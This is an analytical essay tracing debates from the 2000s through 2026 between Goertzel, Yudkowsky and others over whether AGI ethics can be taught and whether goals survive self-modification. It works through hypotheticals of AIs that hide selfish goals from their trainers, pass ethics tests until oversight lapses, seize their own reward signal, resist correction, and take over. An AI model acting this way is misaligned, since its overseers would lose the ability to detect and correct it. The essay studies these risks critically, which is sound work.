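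The same programme's second main goal was to teach Novamente to rewrite the code for its own thinking, perception and action. Goertzel said this still needed a lot of work. Under this plan, Novamente would learn ethics and self-modification at the same time, and he didn't specify a level of ethical development it had to reach before it could change its own code.

In December 2004, a non-profit connected with the project was trying to raise $80,000 to put Novamente in control of a simulated agent by the end of 2005. In *FW*, a message forwarded to SL4, Goertzel (2004) complained that the project had no full-time team and had to fund itself with narrow-AI products.

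By 2012, the developers had OpenCog agents running in virtual worlds, but Goertzel and Pitt still wrote that they "intend" to have human players act as teachers. They gave no measurements of ethical learning. The virtual dog that learned to fetch and the robot controlled by a model of emotion did not test ethics either. Goertzel's project therefore had no experimental support then for the premise that young systems will reveal how AGI ethics works.

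### The selfish AI

Yudkowsky had attacked that premise on the AGI mailing list in 2003. He said, roughly, that Goertzel believed an informal theory of AI morality was enough to start with and programmers would learn the rest by raising a young AI. Goertzel said this was almost right but understated his uncertainty. He was not sure an informal theory would be enough, and was open to discovering that safe progress required a systematic one. He expected to find out by experimenting with AGI systems.

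Yudkowsky replied that Goertzel was still relying on experience to learn whether he needed a theory. Some basic mistakes, he argued, produce no warning until it is too late, and without a theory a programmer cannot know whether he has made one. After such a mistake, the AI seems to learn good values, the programmer makes encouraging discoveries, and the failure appears only once the AI has become superintelligent.

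His example was a programmer who believes that all morality rests on rational self-interest and that an AI's intelligence can grow no faster than linearly. The programmer builds a completely selfish AI, and the following happens:

1. The young AI depends on the programmer for most of its information. He tells it that cooperation serves its interests, and he punishes it when it does not cooperate.
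2. The AI cooperates, because this really is the best way for it to get what it wants. The programmer sees exactly what his theory predicts.
3. To explain why selfish agents cooperate, he has to explain deception, since some forms of cooperation exist to counter it.
4. The AI becomes intelligent enough to see that he is wrong on both points. It could gain more by turning humans into computing material than by trading with them, and its intelligence is growing faster than he thinks.
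5. It hides this from him. It gives him a plausible theory in which humans and AIs build a rich economy together, and it presents the theory as its own current thinking.
6. It asks to experiment with protein synthesis, supposedly to design a better antibiotic and make a large profit. The programmer agrees.
7. A year later, the AI has converted the whole solar system into computing material.

Yudkowsky thought the last step would take much less than a year, but he chose a longer period because Goertzel expected slower self-improvement.

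The AI does not need to be a skilled liar during its early training, because it has nothing to hide while cooperation is its best strategy. A teacher who looked for signs of deception would find none. Suppose, for illustration, that a programmer thinks an AI is equally likely to be kind or selfish. If both types would behave well in every lesson, 300 good lessons leave the chance that it is selfish at 50%. If a selfish AI would misbehave in 1% of lessons, 300 good ones reduce that chance to about 5%. Goertzel's programme can work only if a selfish AI sometimes slips, or if some lessons would make a kind AI and a selfish one act differently.

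A programmer can design such a lesson without a complete theory of AGI morality, for example by leading the AI to believe that it can gain by harming others without being caught. But he first has to suspect that the AI might be selfish, and in Yudkowsky's example the programmer's theory is that selfishness is fine. Yudkowsky therefore makes a strong case for taking rival explanations of good behaviour seriously before training starts, but he does not show that only a full theory can supply them.

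### The AIXI challenge

Yudkowsky wanted to test Goertzel's intuitions on a system that nobody could redefine during the argument. He chose AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent. AIXI considers every computable environment that fits its experience so far and gives more weight to those with shorter programs. An environment with a 10-bit program, for example, has eight times the weight of one with a 13-bit program. AIXI then chooses the action with the greatest expected total reward.

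This would take infinite computing power, so Hutter also described AIXItl, which limits the length and running time of the programs it considers. In a message in *AGI Mail-archiv (excerpt on AIXI)*, Goertzel explained that AIXItl in effect evaluates every program up to a certain length and runs the best one, which makes it far too slow for practical use.

Yudkowsky asked Goertzel to imagine training AIXI by Goertzel's own methods. He asked whether Goertzel would accept a "practice loss" if Yudkowsky could show that the result would wipe out humanity and Goertzel had not foreseen this. If he accepted, Goertzel could continue with Novamente, but he would have to admit that he was not yet ready to build an AI of more than human intelligence.

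If a teacher rewards AIXI for kindness, AIXI will probably learn that kindness leads to reward. Because it seeks only reward, it would have no further reason to be kind if it found a way to seize control of the reward signal. The teacher's lessons would have gone well until then.

Goertzel answered that he had not thought hard about AIXI and had no time to do so that week, because he had a meeting on Novamente funding to attend and a paper on gene networks to finish. He also said that what he noticed about AIXI in a few spare moments was a poor guide to what his team would notice about Novamente, because they understood it far better. Yudkowsky replied that anyone who cannot find the deadly part of a design as simple as AIXI does not know how to make a complicated one safe, and that being too busy to think about a danger does not reduce it.

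Unlike AIXI, Novamente had many goals and processes and did not calculate the action with the highest expected reward, so a failure in AIXI would not prove that Novamente would fail. But the comparison is closer than Goertzel allowed, because Novamente's simplest goal was to satisfy its PleasureNode, and he wanted teachers to raise its pleasure directly when it was around happy people. He needed to explain why Novamente would come to value the people and not just the pleasure.

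Goertzel's other objection was that Yudkowsky had not given even a rough probability of silent failure. He agreed that it could happen and that AI morality was a deep problem, but he did not agree that an AI had no significant chance of turning out well by accident. Yudkowsky said that he could not prove this formally, because silent failure depends on the mistakes people tend to make, but that every error about AI morality he had met so far could lead to it.

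Yudkowsky's stronger claim, that accidental success was practically impossible, came from unpublished work. According to this theory, a moral AI must contain some critical information that is too long to arise by chance. Programmers would have to transfer it from existing humans or recreate human evolution in impossible detail. Yudkowsky asked Goertzel to weigh this as he would the opinion of an expert in a distant field. He also offered a sample that Goertzel could check, a problem he had devised that humans can solve and AIXItl cannot. This is weak evidence for a claim about all moral minds, and Goertzel had good reason to want the argument itself. But Goertzel had no estimate of the risk in his own plan either, and good behaviour in training could not provide one, because failure could be silent.

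Yudkowsky had come to this view recently. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, he recalls that in late 2002 he looked back critically at his 1997 AI proposals. He told Goertzel that he had at first expected to find that AI was hard to get badly wrong.

Yudkowsky put his conclusion about Novamente more bluntly on SL4 in January 2005, in a remark that the computer engineer Wei Dai later quoted. He wrote that if Novamente ever crossed the finish line, everyone would die, and that if he did not believe this he would be working for Goertzel. He had used the same image in 2003, when he doubted that an informal theory could carry a programmer "to the finish line". The 2005 remark shows how confident he was but adds no new argument. At the time, Novamente was still raising money for its first simulated agent.

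### Wang, Hibbard and the speed of takeoff

Pei Wang, who had helped to start Novamente, made a more general case for education. In *Muehlhauser-Wang Dialogue* (2012), he and Luke Muehlhauser, then head of SIAI, debated whether safety research should come before AGI. Muehlhauser thought it should. Wang defines intelligence as adapting with insufficient knowledge and resources, which excludes AIXI because it has unlimited computing power. He thought that an adaptive system's goals would change with experience, whatever they were at the start. In his view, designers could not build a safe AI, just as parents could not choose to have only babies who will never become criminals. Designers would have to control the AI's experience, especially in its early years, and they would learn how to educate it by working with "baby AGIs".

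Wang offered no guarantee, since even a well-meaning system could cause harm through ignorance in a new situation. His argument also creates a problem for educating an AI. If experience keeps changing its goals, later experience can undo what its teachers achieved, and they will not control its experience forever.

Muehlhauser replied that an advanced AI would have a reason to protect its final goals, because it is more likely to achieve them if it keeps them. If he is right, an AI could keep good goals it learned early, but one that had acquired bad goals would try to keep them through the rest of its education. He also listed work that could start without a baby AGI, such as finding out what humans want. One reader of the dialogue pointed out that people are not very good at raising children, even though children have familiar drives and physical limits.

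Education takes time, so the speed of takeoff matters to all of these plans. In May 2003, Bill Hibbard argued on SL4 for a "soft takeoff". He expected years or decades to pass between the first intelligent machines and a very rapid rise in intelligence. He argued that wise action depends on fine value judgements, which a machine can learn only from experience. A superintelligent machine might learn faster than a human but also have more to learn. A soft takeoff would leave time for the public to notice and for governments to regulate AI, which Hibbard considered essential. He wanted machines to learn from human happiness as shown in faces, voices and body language.

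Goertzel agreed that a soft takeoff would allow many safeguards that a hard one would not. But in the message Hibbard was replying to, he said he expected a "semi-hard takeoff", "which doesn't really bring much reassurance". That expectation weakens his case for learning as one goes. By 2010 he expected more gradual progress. Slow progress gives people time to study a system, but the selfish AI could behave well the whole time, so they might still not find its faults.

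Hibbard and Yudkowsky disagreed about whether a machine could learn the wrong value from good examples. Yudkowsky warned that an AI trained to value smiling faces might fill the galaxy with tiny pictures of smiles. In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard called this contradictory because it assumes an AI clever enough to control the galaxy but too stupid to tell a picture from a human face. In a June 2006 exchange, Yudkowsky insisted that the problem applied to supervised and reinforcement learning in general, and Hibbard answered that Yudkowsky had not demonstrated a general problem.

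Hibbard's objection does not remove the danger. An AI might know the difference between smiling faces and pictures of them and still prefer the pictures, if its training had rewarded a feature that both share. His point is stronger if people keep correcting the AI while it learns the difference. They could then notice the wrong preference and change it, if the AI shows it while they still have control. A teacher could try to reveal the preference early by letting the AI choose between cheering up a person and making a picture of a smile. But an AI that understood the test could choose the person until its teachers no longer had control.

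## Whether goals survive self-modification, and whether safety can be proved

An AI that learned good values from its teachers could still lose them by rewriting itself. Goertzel raised this problem in March 2002, in the same draft that introduced the MaximizeFriendliness goal. He presented it as a major weakness in Yudkowsky's plan, but it applied just as much to Novamente.

### Value drift

Goertzel imagined an AI that rewrites itself to stay Friendly but makes a small error, which leaves it slightly worse at judging what is Friendly. He thought such an error was almost inevitable at some point. The AI then uses its poorer judgement to guide the next rewrite. A medical AI, for example, might stop noticing some of the less direct ways patients refuse treatment. When it tests its next version, it checks only whether that version respects the refusals it can still recognise, so the test cannot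 reveal the refusals it now misses.

The AI's idea of Friendliness could also drift over a long series of successful rewrites, without any clear error. According to Goertzel, Yudkowsky expected that an AI capable of sophisticated self-modification would reason too well for this to happen. Goertzel was less sure. He thought an advanced AI might invent a way to keep its concepts fixed, but its concept of Friendliness might already have drifted by then.

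One possible solution is to give the AI a second goal of never letting its concept of Friendliness change substantially, but Goertzel thought this would be extremely hard to achieve because the meaning of each concept in Novamente depends on its relations to all the others. The node for Friendliness could look exactly the same after the AI rewrote itself, yet mean something different because the nodes for "person", "harm" and "consent" had changed.

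Goertzel's first remedy was regular contact with Friendly humans. People who often deal with each other tend to keep the same definitions of concepts, which he considered a key aspect of culture, and an AI that regularly dealt with people might do the same. This is better than a fixed label because it can correct errors after they happen. However, a far more intelligent AI might change human ideas about Friendliness more than humans changed its own.

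### Abstract values and the dual network

Goertzel's second remedy was to put abstract values at the top, in keeping with his dual-network theory of mind. In his May 2002 essay, he called the dual network an "attractor" for complex systems, meaning a form they tend to settle into. An AI that began with abstract values at the top would already have this form, so it would have less reason to reorganise its values than one that began with "be good to humans" at the top.

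Goertzel also drew on the history of human morality. Nearly all humans value human life, but they disagree about capital punishment and abortion. If beings with the same biology differ this much, he argued, nobody should expect an AGI to arrive at modern Western morals by itself. This evidence also counts against his own remedy, which was to teach "be good to humans" as a specific value underneath the abstract ones. People who share basic values differ most in their specific ones, so an AI could keep its abstract values and still stop being good to humans.

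Within days, Yudkowsky (2002) objected in *Ben's Thoughts on AI Morality* that Goertzel had confused the structure of categories with the structure of events. Categories run from general to specific, while goals run from ends to means. If a parent earns money to feed her child, for instance, feeding the child is the higher goal, although it is more concrete than money.

Yudkowsky added that goals tend to centre on "basic-level" categories, which are roughly the most general categories that are still easy to picture. Most people can picture a chair, but not furniture in general. He thought much of Friendliness was at this level, or would be for a suitably developed AI. Even very abstract goals could be stable if the AI linked them to concrete ones and received feedback on them, perhaps just from a programmer pressing a yes/no button.

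This is a good answer to the claim that top goals have to be abstract. In his own essay, Goertzel suggests "value and protect children" as a basic human value, which is fairly concrete. He explains it by evolution, since mammals have to care for their young. An AI has no such history, so he could still argue that concern for humans would be unnatural to it, but that argument is separate from the one about abstraction. Yudkowsky's reply also does not explain how programmers could give useful feedback to an AI that had become much more intelligent than they were.

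Goertzel and Yudkowsky had argued a few days earlier about whether an AI's goals behave like the weather. Goertzel pointed out that heuristic arguments about the stability of weather systems had been popular until Edward Lorenz's work on chaos became well known. He expected the real study of goal stability to begin only when researchers had AIs about as intelligent as chimpanzees. Yudkowsky answered that a self-improving AI makes choices, and that seeing its development as random drift would mean overlooking the forces that make it more than that.

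An AI's goals can drift even when it chooses its own changes, as the AI in Goertzel's example does, because it judges those changes by a standard that has already gone wrong. Yudkowsky gave a better answer when he proposed that the AI treat its current goals as an approximation and look for evidence that they are mistaken. But the AI would also have to keep this attitude through all its rewrites.

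### Independent risks

Yudkowsky later described the danger in terms of probability. Suppose each self-modification has the same chance p of corrupting the AI's goals, whatever happened in earlier ones. The chance that the goals survive n modifications is then

(1 − p)ⁿ.

If p, the chance that any one change corrupts the goals, is 0.001, the goals have about a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 changes and a 0.7% chance of surviving 5,000. Yudkowsky had a billion changes in mind. For an even chance of surviving that many, p would have to be about 0.7 in a billion.

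He criticised people who would be content with a safety measure that seemed to have a 40% chance of working. If they never examined it closely enough to notice a risk that recurs with every change, its real chance of working would be close to zero. He thought exact methods might prevent the recurring risk, because an AI's early self-modification takes place on computer chips, which are highly deterministic, though he said he was not asking for perfect safety.

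The risks are not independent if the changes can succeed or fail for a common reason. Suppose an AI checks every change with the same method, and there is a 10% chance that the method has a flaw that soon ruins the AI's goals. Otherwise, the method works perfectly. The goals then have about a 90% chance of surviving 1,000 changes or 5,000. The risk per change may also fall as the AI becomes more competent. If it starts at 0.001 and halves with each change, the goals have about a 99.8% chance of surviving any number of changes.

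The formula also assumes that nobody repairs the damage, so it does not describe Goertzel's AI, whose human companions keep correcting it. They can repair the damage only if they notice it and the AI still accepts correction.

### GOLEM

Goertzel did design a system intended to keep its goals. Goertzel (2014), in *GOLEM*, makes an "informal but careful argument" that an AI with this design may be able to preserve its initial goals while radically increasing its intelligence. GOLEM stands for Goal-Oriented LEarning Meta-Architecture. It is an outer layer that can go around many different kinds of AGI, and it uses a powerful narrow AI to estimate probabilities. A simplified system of this type could work as follows:

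1. The AGI proposes a change to its own program.
2. The probability estimator predicts what will happen with the change and without it.
3. The outer layer scores both predictions according to the original goals.
4. The system adopts the change if it has the better score, and then considers another.

This would avoid the problem in Goertzel's drift argument, because the system would judge every new version by the original goals. The difficulty is the amount of computing it needs, because the estimator has to predict the behaviour of programs more intelligent than any that have run before, including the changes they will make to themselves. With just ten possible changes at each stage, six stages give a million possible sequences.

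In his 2010 essay for the IEET, Goertzel called GOLEM "horribly computationally inefficient" compared with OpenCog, and in 2012 he said it was unclear whether anyone could ever build GOLEM. But he considered it closer to a provably Friendly AI than anything SIAI had made public.

GOLEM would preserve bad goals as readily as good ones. If its outer layer cannot change, it also faces an objection Goertzel later made in his 2024 paper on metagoals, that the adaptable parts of a system often find ways around the fixed parts. An AI might also persuade or bribe someone to change the parts it could not change itself.

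### Goals that are allowed to change

In 2020 Goertzel considered an AI that deliberately improves its goals. He let A stand for a beneficial aim, such as a world in which all sentient beings experience growth, joy and choice. The AI's goal G is then:

achieve A, create an improved goal G₁, and fulfil G₁.

The improved goal, G₁, has to add something to G while staying true to its spirit. Because G₁ includes the same instruction, it leads to G₂, then G₃, and so on. Goertzel wanted to know whether the goals in this series would eventually become almost identical.

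If the series has a limit, it must be a goal that stays the same when something is added to it. Only an infinite goal can do this, just as an endless list of 1s is unchanged when another 1 is put at the front. Goertzel described such a goal using a form of set theory in which sets can contain themselves. He also proposed measuring the distance between two goals by turning each into a graph and then into a family of fractals. He thought it plausible that the series would converge by this measure, but he did not prove it.

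Even if he is right, the result does little to reassure humans, because an AI's goals can become stable after moving far from where they started. Suppose the first revision moves the goal 100 units, the second moves it another 50 in the same direction, and each later one moves it half as far as the one before. The tenth revision moves the goal only about 0.2 units, so the AI can be confident that its goals are now stable, but they are almost 200 units from where they started. Goertzel drew the same conclusion, and knew of no reason to believe that an AI starting with roughly human goals would avoid radical drift in the early stages. His argument also assumes that each goal is true to the spirit of the last, and an AI whose judgement has worsened could be wrong about that.

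In 2024 Goertzel proposed "metagoals", which are goals about how an AI's other goals should change. Some are meant to keep the top goals stable, while others let them change at a moderate pace. He represents the AI as a probability distribution over its possible states and uses fixed-point theorems to look for a distribution that further updates would not change. The contraction mapping theorem provides a way to approach this distribution step by step. Schauder's theorem can show that such a distribution exists under other conditions, but not how to find it, so the AI needs a more complex search to approximate it.

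Goertzel only sketches the proofs, and he writes that the problem will not be "fully solvable in any general and realistic way". Limiting the pace of change would give people more time to notice it, but would not limit how far the goals eventually move. A goal that moves at most one unit per revision can be 1,000 units from where it started after 1,000 revisions.

### The "Scary Idea"

In his 2010 essay, Goertzel said he had never seen a clear argument for SIAI's "Scary Idea" that AGI without a proof of safety would probably end humanity. So he assembled one from four premises that he attributed to SIAI's supporters.

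| Premise | Goertzel's answer |
|---|---|
| A mind chosen at random from all possible minds would almost certainly not be friendly to humans. | This is plausible, but great intelligence might bring a sense of connection with other beings. |
| Human value is complex and fragile, so an AI with roughly human values would probably soon lose respect for them. | Human values have changed over time and already take many forms, so they are probably fairly robust. |
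| A hard takeoff is fairly likely once AGI reaches a certain level, and humans could do little to stop it. | It is possible, but very unlikely before an AGI has obviously matched a highly intelligent human. |
| A hard takeoff would very probably produce an AGI that does not respect humans' right to exist, unless the original design was provably Friendly. | Nobody knows the probability, which depends on features that researchers have yet to identify. |

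Goertzel agreed that the argument makes sense if one accepts its premises, but he objected that SIAI had shown only that a disaster was possible and then treated it as likely.

His answer about fragile values is the least convincing. Human values have changed among people with similar brains and bodies, and in 2002 he had warned that an AGI built on different principles would not naturally share our morals. On LessWrong, a discussion site closely associated with Yudkowsky, one reader said the main danger was that programmers would underestimate how hard it is to give an AI nearly human values in the first place, not that such values would diverge quickly. Another reader compared AGI with ordinary software, which nearly always has bugs in untested situations. An AI might repair its own bugs, but it would not repair a fault in its values that it did not consider a fault.

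A third reader worried about what would happen if an AGI's source code became public. Carefully checking each new version makes errors less likely but takes longer, so less careful rivals could get ahead. This is a serious problem for an open-source project like OpenCog. Goertzel recognised part of it. He feared that "nasty people" would take early AGIs and hastily build a superhuman one that did harm of its own accord. He insisted this was different from the Scary Idea, but the outcome could be the same.

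Goertzel also doubted that anyone could prove an AGI safe. Any proof would depend on assumptions about the physical world that physicists might later revise. People do not know how to turn "safety" or "Friendliness" into a precise mathematical goal. He suspected that any highly intelligent system with realistic computing resources would be somewhat unpredictable.

The problem of defining the goal is the most serious of these, because a flawless proof about the wrong goal would not protect anyone. The point about physics is weaker, because engineers also rely on assumptions that could be false, and Yudkowsky was not asking for certainty. A proof could still rule out some kinds of failure, such as a risk of corruption each time the AI rewrites itself.

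In *Goertzel on Friendly AI*, the economist Robin Hanson doubted that a single hidden machine could take over the world within a month, and doubted that a proof could restrain one that did. He still expected future minds to have values unlike ours, because uncontrolled evolution in a competitive world would produce such values. He thought this was acceptable, if not ideal, and preferable to the risks of a world government set up to prevent it. If Hanson is right, human values could lose their influence even if every individual AI kept the goals it started with.

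Goertzel wanted to study early systems first, but he also argued that delay does harm, since people die every day of diseases that advanced AGI might help cure. These deaths are a reason to accept some risk, but how much risk is acceptable depends on the probability of disaster, which he said he could not estimate.

### The dialogue with Muehlhauser

In 2012 Goertzel debated these questions with Luke Muehlhauser. Goertzel complained that SIAI's supporters kept arguing that random minds would be unfriendly, although nobody was proposing to build one. He wanted to build a mind with a friendly-looking goal system and raise it with care. Muehlhauser conceded that SIAI had never published an argument for the Scary Idea that was clear and formal enough to satisfy him.

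The philosopher Nick Bostrom's "orthogonality thesis" holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. Goertzel accepted that this might be true in principle but thought that intelligence and goals were closely connected in practice. His example of a very stupid goal for a very intelligent AI was rearranging every molecule in the universe into an image of Mickey Mouse. He expected an AI with this goal to drift towards something more sensible as it interacted with the world.

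Muehlhauser asked why an advanced AI's goals would change, since he thought it would protect its final goals. Goertzel replied that pursuing explicit goals takes a lot of computing power, so any real system will also depend on processes that do not serve those goals directly, and these processes could gradually change the system's goals.

That reply is reasonable, but if such processes can lead an AI away from a stupid goal, they can also lead it away from a kind one. Goertzel therefore needs some reason to think that drift generally improves an AI's goals. In the dialogue he said that the Mickey Mouse goal was out of harmony with the cosmos, but admitted that he could not yet make this idea precise. He also thought that an AI that only wants to calculate the digits of pi would probably end up with a less idiotic goal. One reader responded that some humans happily devote their lives to pi.

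At the end, Goertzel said that both sides had strong intuitions and much weaker arguments. His own intuition was that OpenCog would turn out benevolent if people raised it properly, but he could fully defend with arguments only the claim that it "might".

### Goertzel's view of extinction risk since 2025

Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025. Goertzel replied in *Why “Everyone Dies” Gets AGI All Wrong*. He agreed that nobody can be certain AGI will not cause human extinction, but he thought it a huge leap from there to "everybody dies", and said his conclusion was largely the same as in 2010. One reader pointed out that he had overstated the book's claim. Yudkowsky and Soares predict disaster if superintelligence is built with anything like current techniques, but that does not mean beneficial AGI is impossible.

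Goertzel now puts more emphasis on a link between intelligence and compassion. He points out that mammals tend to be both more intelligent and more compassionate than reptiles, and that humans have a broader compassion than most other mammals. But evolution could explain this without any general link. In his 2002 essay, Goertzel himself suggested that humans are compassionate because compassion was useful to their ancestors. An AI would not inherit this trait just by being intelligent. He also takes the influence of training on large language models as a sign that AIs can learn values. This is evidence that training can change behaviour, but silent failure remains possible.

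Goertzel was more cautious in *Ben Goertzel Wants to Build AGI Even FASTER*, a debate with the podcast host Liron Shapira. When Shapira asked whether superintelligent AI could kill everyone, Goertzel agreed that it could and said that even subhuman AI might, for example if buggy code gained control of a country's weapons. He thought a superintelligence might well converge on compassionate values even if it started out "kind of nasty", but said he had tried to convince himself of this and not quite managed it. He called the orthogonality thesis "dishonest and misleading", but considered it an open question whether an AGI with human-like values would keep them.

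Goertzel also argues that AGI would be safer if thousands or millions of people helped to build and govern it, because no small group could then impose a narrow goal. Decentralisation would protect against a dictator or a reckless company, but it would also make a dangerous system harder to stop, and it would not remove the competitive pressures that Hanson described. In 2012 Goertzel and Pitt also hoped that a community of AGIs could correct a member that went astray. By 2024 Goertzel doubted that having AIs watch each other would keep their goals on course, since the watchers would need suitable motives themselves.

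Goertzel remains opposed to slowing AI development. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, called on leading laboratories to improve their models more slowly. Goertzel (2026), in *The Depth-Psychology of Dario’s Precalculatedly Abortive “AI Slowdown”*, agreed that the risks were real and that developers were not taking enough care. But he thought that Amodei and his supporters were mixing sincere concern with self-interest and elitism. He also called the thesis of Yudkowsky and Soares's book "extremely incorrect".

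Goertzel now expects human-level AGI in about 2029, and he told Shapira that progress would accelerate after that, because such a system could revise its own code and build new hardware. The debate's published outline puts the step from AGI to superintelligence at "a matter of months". This leaves little time to follow his plan of studying early systems before deciding what to build next. Researchers would have to learn most of what they need from systems below the human level and hope that those lessons still applied to minds far above it.
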